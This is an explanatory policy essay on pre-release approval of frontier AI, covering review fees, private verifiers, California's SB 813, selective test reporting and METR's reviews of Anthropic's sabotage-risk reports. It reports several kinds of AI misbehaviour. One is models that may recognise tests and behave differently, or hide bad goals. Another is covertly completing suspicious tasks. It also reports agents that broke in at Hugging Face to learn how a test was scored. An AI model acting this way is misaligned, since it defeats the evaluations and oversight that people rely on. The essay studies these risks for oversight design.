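American drug companies have paid for much of their own review since 1992. A company pays a fee with its application, now more than $4 million for a new drug with clinical data. The FDA spends the money on reviewers and in return promises to meet deadlines. Before the fees, reviews often took two years or more, and the typical time soon fell to about one year. Fees could work for AI as well. If 200 reviewers, at $400,000 each per year, handled 20 applications a year, each application would cost $4 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

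Deadlines are the riskier half of that bargain. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines ran into more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the finding. Even so, an AI law should copy one feature of drug review, which is that a missed deadline does not approve the product. (Agencies that live on fees may also grow too close to the companies that pay them.)

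The obvious way for regulators to attract more experts is to pay them more. In 2016 Congress let the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary, and it could do the same for an AI agency. Many researchers earn more than that at AI companies, but some would accept less to do this work. Secondments, in which a company or university lends an expert for a year or two, cost the regulator less, but a reviewer who expects to return to OpenAI may judge the company's safety case too leniently.

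The same small group of experts already moves between policy research, AI companies and government. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer on California's rules, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state's emergency services office.

Countries could also share the work of reviewing safety cases. Since 2019 the FDA has reviewed some cancer drugs at the same time as regulators in other countries. The agencies compare findings but decide separately. The British and American AI institutes tested models together in 2024. Sharing results would spare the EU from repeating an experiment that Britain had already done well, but if one agency made a mistake, the others could repeat it. A government may also hesitate to share information about weaknesses in a model that its own military or intelligence agencies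 use.

AI could do some of the review, such as checking whether each claim in a 300-page safety case has a test behind it, or rerunning thousands of prompts overnight. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant in 2025, and some of them told CNN that it made up studies. A person can catch that kind of error by looking up the reference. A blind spot that the assistant shares with the model under review is harder to catch, so regulators should at least avoid relying on a model from the same developer.

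### Private verifiers

Governments could instead let private bodies do most of the reviewing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* treats this as one of the two strongest ways to vet models, alongside review by CAISI. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had worked out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and licenses private regulators whose methods achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fail.

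Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. But companies would have a reason to pick the most lenient one, so the government has to be able to tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. Hadfield and Clark propose that it do this by checking outcomes. That could work for common harms such as fraud, because a bad regulator's clients would soon have worse records. It works badly for catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one may both have a perfect record until the first disaster. The government would then have to judge their methods, which takes much the same skill as judging a safety case. Aviation has shown the danger of delegating safety checks. American officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed.

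California adopted a much weaker version in September 2026. SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical experts and can assess an AI system's risks. Verifiers may take money from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

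SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier and gives them little reason to do so voluntarily. The first versions would have protected certified developers in lawsuits, initially with a defence against liability and later with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive. A summer version would have had a state commission write safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but legislators removed that provision in August.

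The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. The state agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5–10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025)). Neither law shifts the burden of proof to developers, but together they could supply the verifiers that a later law might require developers to use.

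The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813. It pointed out that an applicant to become a verifier needs no minimum experience, no record of similar work and no independent check of its methods. The group has an interest in avoiding audits, but this criticism is fair, because a state designation will impress courts and customers even if the verifier is not very good.

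On 18 November a panel that included Hadfield recommended stronger rules to Governor Newsom. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also suggested that California consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. If the state assigned auditors, strict ones would no longer lose clients, which would remove much of that pressure, but officials would need to know which auditor suits which model.

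The Carnegie report recommends a more gradual approach. It supports California's existing system under SB 53, in which companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. To make that verification work, the report calls for California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Better incident reports would be especially useful to reviewers, who could compare a safety case's predictions with what later went wrong.

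New York is relying on universities to test AI models. In November it launched a programme with more than 80 scientists and the state's own computing power, but the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly (Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*). They therefore could not judge a safety case for an unreleased chatbot, though they could try to jailbreak one that is already on sale.

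### Should capacity come first?

Critics of approval rules argue that governments should build up expertise before they take on the duty to decide. An agency that can't follow the technical argument may refuse everything it doesn't understand, or it may approve whatever looks most professional. If it approves a dangerous model, the public will trust that model more than it would have without the approval. The Business Software Alliance similarly argues, about verifiers, that the state should first decide where it needs audits and what they should examine.

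Supporters of affirmative safety reply that agencies become skilled by doing the job. The FDA grew from a handful of medical officers to its present size largely by reviewing drugs. Giving an agency a duty to review applications also helps it get funding, because a legislature can ignore a research centre more easily than applicants angry about delays. The EU's experience fits this so far, since the Commission advertised new posts as its enforcement powers took effect.

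Britain's AI institute became good at testing models without any power to refuse them approval, so a government can build technical skill before it has that power. But the institute has never had to decide whether an inconclusive safety case was good enough and then defend that decision against a company's lawyers. It also depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

Under affirmative safety, a shortage of reviewers delays safe models rather than letting dangerous ones through. But delays are expensive, and a government under pressure to clear a backlog may tell its reviewers to lower their standards.

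A legislature could avoid most of this by at first requiring approval only for the five most capable new models each year. At 30 reviewer-months per model, the agency would need 15 reviewers and about $6 million. CAISI could cover that even with its present budget, if it could find the 15 people.

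## How can misleading or mistaken safety claims be caught?

A safety case can mislead a regulator even if every sentence in it is true. The developer decides which tests to run and report, how hard its testers try, which version of the model they test, and which dangers they look for. Any of these choices can make a dangerous model look safe.

Suppose the developer with the 12 disputed answers has a newer model that gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions about biological weapons. A round of 200 questions has about a 13% chance of producing no dangerous answers. If the developer runs five rounds with fresh questions, there is about an even chance that at least one will produce none, and the developer could report only that round.

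The testers could also ask each question once, in plain words, never retrain the model to stop refusing, and then truthfully report that it gave them no help. Or they could test the model behind a strict filter, which the company loosens when customers complain. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, lists other changes that can make a test result out of date, such as giving the model a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. It also warns that auditors may examine a company's best-behaved product while a riskier internal version goes unchecked. A developer can also choose a convenient threat, for example by testing whether the model helps amateurs make known weapons but not whether it helps trained biologists design new ones.

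Many of these omissions are honest mistakes, and some organisations avoid finding out what they would rather not know. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted while companies formally complied with the rules, and a regulator that looked only for lies would miss such problems.

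### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could make the nose rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. In the early design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing let it act at low speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. At low speeds, one faulty sensor was enough to set it off. The Seattle Times later reported that a safety analysis Boeing had sent to the Federal Aviation Administration still gave the old limit.

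That March, before he knew about the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set pilot training agreed, because they thought the software would almost never activate. In November the pilot saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct the mistake, and MCAS stayed out of the manual.

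Boeing also had a worrying test result. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator knew about this result, but none reported it to the agency.

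In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors triggered MCAS on two flights, and it pushed the nose down again and again. The crashes killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was about $244 million. (A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year.)

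The regulator had approved a description that no longer matched the aircraft, and the people who could have corrected it worked for Boeing. It would have helped to have direct access to the simulator records and a rule that cancelled approval whenever a company made a safety system more powerful without reporting the change. A longer safety case would probably have helped less, since the regulator already had plenty of documents.

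A test on the right product can also mislead a regulator. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. A frontier model that recognises tests could behave differently in real use without anyone programming it to, so an AI regulator would need records from real use too.

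### Can suspicion force developers to disclose?

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sceptical buyer can sometimes get a seller to reveal everything. Their argument applies to regulators too. Suppose four developers know that their models have a 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of causing serious harm, and each can either prove its figure or stay silent. If the regulator treats every silent developer as average, at 2.5%, the developers with 1% and 2% do better by disclosing. Only the developers with 3% and 4% are still silent, so the regulator raises its estimate for them to 3.5%. The developer with 3% then discloses, and everyone can work out that the last one has 4%.

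In this example, the regulator learns the full truth by assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent. But the argument depends on several assumptions that often fail for frontier AI.

A regulator can catch a developer hiding evidence only if it knows the developer has that evidence. If it doesn't know which tests were run, it can't tell a developer hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test. A developer that fears the result can also avoid the test.

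The public can infer that hidden evidence is bad only if disclosing it would also do little harm. Detailed results about biological weapons could help terrorists, and training methods could help competitors. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This reason is plausible, so the public can't conclude that the hidden evidence is bad.

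The regulator must also be able to check the evidence and tell good results from bad ones, which is hard when biologists disagree about the same 12 answers. It needs the power to act on its suspicions too. Affirmative safety provides that power by counting missing evidence against the developer.

Disclosure does a company much less harm when it is confidential, because the company can show a regulator what it would never show a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This is close to the scepticism in the 1981 papers, but auditors can apply it only to evidence they know to ask for.

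### When is a bad product worth submitting?

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study companies that know their product is bad but may submit it anyway. Let C be the cost of the required test, R the profit from approval, and a the probability that a bad product passes. The company's expected profit from submitting is

aR − C

So it pays to submit a bad product whenever aR is greater than C.

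Suppose the test costs $50 million and a bad product has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected payoff from submitting a bad product, aR, is $50 million, so the company just breaks even. If approval is worth $10 billion, aR is $500 million, and the company expects to gain $450 million by submitting a product it knows is bad. To deter it, the regulator would have to make the test strict enough that fewer than 0.5% of bad products pass.

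Even a regulator with quite a good test can approve many ineffective products if companies submit enough of them. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones pass the test. If companies submit 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs don't work.

Bates and colleagues also apply the condition to simplified versions of American drug rules. Under a rule that requires two successful trials, a placebo has about 1 chance in 1,600 of approval. Submitting a placebo would then lose money on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but make money if it is worth $100 billion. Under a much looser rule that requires only one success in two trials, a placebo has an expected profit of $444 million if approval is worth $10 billion. They note that the FDA isn't normally this lenient, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after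 one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

The temptation to submit a bad product for approval could be much stronger in AI. By the time a developer applies to release a model, it has already paid for training, so only the remaining costs affect its decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic audit costs $300,000–600,000. If an application costs $500,000 and approval is worth $10 billion, a developer would expect to lose money by submitting a bad model only if the review approved fewer than 1 in 20,000 of them, and nobody has shown that an AI test is that reliable.

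Real companies seldom know for certain that their product is bad, and they also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty can enter the same calculation. If a company that gets a bad product approved has a probability d of being caught and then pays a fine F, its expected profit is

a(R − dF) − C

In the $10 billion example, dF has to be at least $9 billion to remove the profit. If the company has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would need to be at least $18 billion.

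Bates and colleagues propose capping a company's profits and raising the cap as its evidence gets stronger. If 1 in 20 bad products pass a $50 million test, the cap would be 20 times the test's cost, or $1 billion. If only 1 in 400 passed, the cap could rise to $20 billion. An AI regulator would struggle to cap profits directly, but it could limit the number of customers until the developer supplied better evidence. This would give the developer a reason to choose a stricter test for a model it believed was safe.

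### What can the law require?

California's SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them. "Misleading" could well cover a developer that reports one clean round of tests and leaves out four bad ones. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is also trivial compared with the fine in the last example.

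American nuclear law treats some omissions as false statements. A company that found a geological fault under its planned plant in Virginia failed to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission important information about it. The Commission fined the company for "material false statements", and in 1978 a federal appeals court agreed that an omission could count as one, even if the company had not meant to deceive anyone. An AI law could copy this rule, but it would need to specify which facts matter, because honest developers might otherwise send the regulator every document they have.

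#### Registering tests in advance

Selective reporting is easier to detect if someone knows which tests a company planned. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the FDA's files, which included the trials companies had registered with the agency. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, but by the FDA's assessment only 51% did.

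An AI developer could likewise tell the regulator in advance which version of a model it will test, how many questions it will ask, who will judge the answers, and what result would count against release. It would then have to report every registered test, including any it stopped early. This would prevent the trick with five rounds. But developers run thousands of automatic tests during training, many only to find software faults, so a law could require registration only for tests that the safety case will rely on. A developer could still run an unregistered rehearsal and register the test only if it went well. To catch this, the regulator would need access to the company's computer records.

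#### Raw results and whistleblowers

FDA reviewers can get data on individual patients and redo a company's analysis. The AI equivalent would include full transcripts of the model's answers, the graders' instructions, and records of which safeguards were switched on. With these, a biologist could read the 12 disputed answers instead of relying on the developer's summary.

Some facts may never appear in those records. An employee might know that managers cancelled a test because they feared the result. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger if their jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. An engineer in another role who noticed that the company had released a different model from the one it tested might have to rely on weaker general laws. A broader law could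 protect anyone, including contractors, who gave such information to the regulator.

### Paying people to argue against the developer

Reviewers tend to judge an argument on its own terms. Older industries therefore give other people a chance to attack it.

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to question both a drug's maker and the FDA's own reviewers at a public meeting. In 2020, one such committee considered aducanumab, and none of its 11 members agreed that the successful trial was good enough to be the main evidence that the drug worked. The committee had found the weakness in the company's case, but its advice was not binding, and the FDA approved the drug the following year. Three committee members then resigned.

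In nuclear licensing, people who might be affected by a plant can ask for a hearing before a panel that includes technical experts. They must raise a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion, and the company has to answer. This process can expose a weak assumption that the regulator's staff had accepted, but it takes time and money, and opponents usually have to pay for their own lawyers and scientists. With an unreleased AI model, opponents would need access to secret information just to know what to dispute.

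A regulator could pay a team to refute the safety case, giving it the same access as the people who wrote the case and a bonus for each serious flaw it finds. Anthropic already has an internal team that reviews its risk reports, but its members work for the company whose argument they are attacking. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they found several, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. For similar reviews, a regulator could choose the team and charge the applicant for the work.

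### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has done the most detailed public reviews of an AI developer's safety claims. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed in March 2026 and covered the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR could read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The review again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might have recognised that it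 was being tested. METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own, and had made few predictions that a test could refute.

The private answers also revealed a mistake. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious task, but the experiments had methodological problems and the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

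METR found larger problems when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

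METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five had in fact never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. Outside reviewers can catch this sort of mistake fairly easily, provided they can see how the company got from individual answers to its summary.

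METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

Under affirmative safety, Anthropic's section on research would therefore have failed in the form METR first received, even though METR thought its conclusion was true. A regulator could have let Anthropic fix the section by adding METR's test results. But some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from months of public use, which no applicant could offer a regulator deciding before release.

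For its November assessment, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger behind thezvi.)

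METR and Redwood Research also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. METR concluded from the agents' behaviour and reasoning that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. A safety case that relied on hiding the answers better would therefore not have addressed the apparent main reason for the attack. The investigations came after the harm, whereas a regulator under affirmative safety would want such scrutiny beforehand.

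None of these reviewers could stop a release. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of the research claims, but did not use it. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but AI companies provide access and free use of their models. An evaluator that loses a company's goodwill could lose this access.

### Reviewers inside the companies

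In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own staff, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published later that month, explains why this might help. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release, so they could not see what happened during training or internal use, or whether the company's monitoring covered all its models. Apollo tests models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if AI companies accepted this argument.

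Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools in October. Anthropic's staff can speak to them much as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Some other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and need permission to publish.

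These terms are better than the earlier veto. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend, because the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025 and Anthropic will pay for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

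OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. These commitments are all voluntary, so a company could withdraw them just when an evaluator found a problem that would cost it money. A licence could make continued access for evaluators a condition of operating.

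### How much access would a regulator need?

The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* show which kinds of misleading claim a given amount of access could expose.

| Level of assurance | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; several versions of one model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
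| 2. Moderate | Months; full safety cases, samples of test records, staff interviews | Favourable results picked from a larger set; careless practices | Hidden models or training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; all models and records, constant monitoring | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
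| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 would probably have caught the five rounds of questions and the survey mistake. But it assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may have good reason to do so. The paper estimated in January 2026 that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

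METR's staff-level access at Anthropic has some features of level 3, but METR cannot examine everything because it is barred from seeing architectural details. Level 3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. An application fee collected by the regulator would meet that condition, as long as the regulator decided who received the money.

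## What does too much caution cost?

Wrongly refusing approval can kill people, just as wrongly granting it can, but the victims are much harder to identify. If a regulator approves a drug that destroys people's livers, doctors can name the patients and newspapers can interview their families. If it delays a good drug by two years, some people die of the disease in the meantime, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market think tank FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Officials therefore get much more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. A paper from the Mercatus Center argues that this has made the FDA too cautious.

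People harmed by a delay can sometimes draw attention to it. In October 1988, people with AIDS and their supporters blockaded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes over the next few years. AI companies would probably attract even more attention, since a developer whose model is delayed by review can hire lobbyists and tell millions of customers what they are missing. An AI regulator might therefore be less inclined than the FDA to refuse approval.

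### Fewer new drugs after 1962

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what Americans lost when Congress tightened drug approval in 1962. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To separate the law's effect from other changes, Peltzman built a statistical model using data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions pharmacies sold, how much people spent on doctors, and how many new drugs were already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. As a rough check, he compared the US with Britain. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

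Patients would have lost little without these drugs if most of the drugs didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a useless drug, however good its advertising. But drugs from before 1962 mostly kept their market share for four years, so he concluded that few were useless. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never arrived, and about $50 million more because drug companies faced less competition. They saved at most about $140 million a year on ineffective drugs. The net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicine.

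Other economists soon challenged Peltzman's study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment that shares its title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman's method depends on doctors and patients noticing whether a drug works. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that admired the study, expected the FDA to attack this premise. The premise does look weak, because many people get better anyway and credit whatever they took. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 drug products from before 1962, it judged about 30% of them ineffective.

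Some of Peltzman's own data also suggest that the law screened out bad drugs. Using the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as "not effective", but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He thought the difference might be due to chance, and calculated that the waste was small in both periods. His prediction rests on only 15 years of data, and the thalidomide disaster could have made companies more careful even without a new law. Still, the drop in new drugs was so large that approval very probably caused some of it, though how much patients lost is much less certain.

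A regulator can also be too strict about one disease and too lenient about another. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this chance should be to minimise the total harm to patients. They used American data on the damage each disease does, and counted both the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects and the harm from rejecting a drug that works.

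For pancreatic cancer, the best error rate was 23.9–27.8%, about ten times the usual limit, because these patients lose far more if a good drug never reaches them than if they take a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best rate was 1.2–1.5%, so the usual limit is too lenient. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

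### The first device of its kind

Regulators can be especially slow to review a new kind of product. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first medical device in each new category with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review. A delay that long costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that objective FDA guidelines for nine devices cut later approval times by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Much of the delay, then, seems to have come from companies and reviewers not knowing what an application should contain.

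Frontier AI developers would start in the same position, because no regulator has published a complete set of tests for them to pass. *Certified Safe* lists excessive regulatory overhead among the five main challenges for AI approval, and recommends that agencies and companies research ways to reduce it before approval begins. Stern's results suggest that writing down the requirements early would be a good start.

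Relaxing the rules can also help once a technology is familiar. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied cases in which the FDA eased its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Companies then developed more and better devices of the types with eased rules, and procedures that used them became cheaper. But these cases provide little evidence about how strictly to regulate the first device of a kind.

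### Reactors and coal

American nuclear plants became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s, partly because of regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission often changed its requirements during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much regulation contributed to the rise in nuclear construction costs. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. Some soft costs, such as extra inspections and paperwork, may result from regulation. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. South Korea also licenses its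 reactors, yet its construction costs fell over several decades, probably in part because it kept building similar designs.

When a country builds fewer reactors, it usually burns more coal or gas. In a 2007 *Lancet* article, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while gas killed about 3 and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal plants like these would kill about 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas about 20. Modern coal plants can be much cleaner. American power companies cancelled many reactors because demand grew more slowly than they expected, so regulators were not responsible for all the coal burned afterward.

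Japan came closer to a direct test of strict permission rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its reactors shut down and had to meet new safety standards before they could restart. Japan imported more fossil fuel, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the reduced heating caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities by 2014. Their estimate shows that keeping a technology switched off can be dangerous, although it does not account for accidents that the shutdown may have prevented.

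### Does the same lesson apply to AI?

Delaying a frontier model could do similar harm. A better model might help chemists find a drug sooner, help doctors spot a rare disease, or help a hospital repair its software before criminals break in. Delaying a general-purpose model holds back all of these uses at once, whereas delaying a drug affects people with one disease.

The losses may be smaller than they look, though. Customers can usually keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvements. A drug that a new model helps to discover will also spend years in trials, but delaying the model by six months can still delay the drug by six months. Companies also have a reason to overstate what they lose from delay. Until 2026, the claim that delays under the EU's medical device rules reduced innovation rested largely on self-reports, according to *The European Medical Device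 Ecosystem* (2026).

The high error rate for pancreatic cancer is no guide to the standard for biological weapons. Patients can reasonably accept the risk because they also stand to benefit, but the victims of a pandemic would have no such choice, and withdrawing the model would not undo the harm. The rate would be a better guide for a medical model whose mistakes affected only patients who had agreed to use it.

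In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins argues that a mistake by the national AI department that Sanders and Casar propose would affect the whole country, whereas states could try different rules and correct their errors separately. This is a fair argument about excessive caution, but it is weaker for excessive leniency, because a dangerous model that one state allows can harm people in all the others.

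### Why a better technology might deserve a slower start

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of when caution is worthwhile. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, but nobody knows at first whether it does. If disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become. The longer no disaster occurs, the more confident people become that none will.

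In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's annual output with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the gain from switching now. The right side is the chance of getting trapped in a disaster, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

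In this model, a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. One reason is that the damage after a disaster would also grow faster. The other is that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies wider use.

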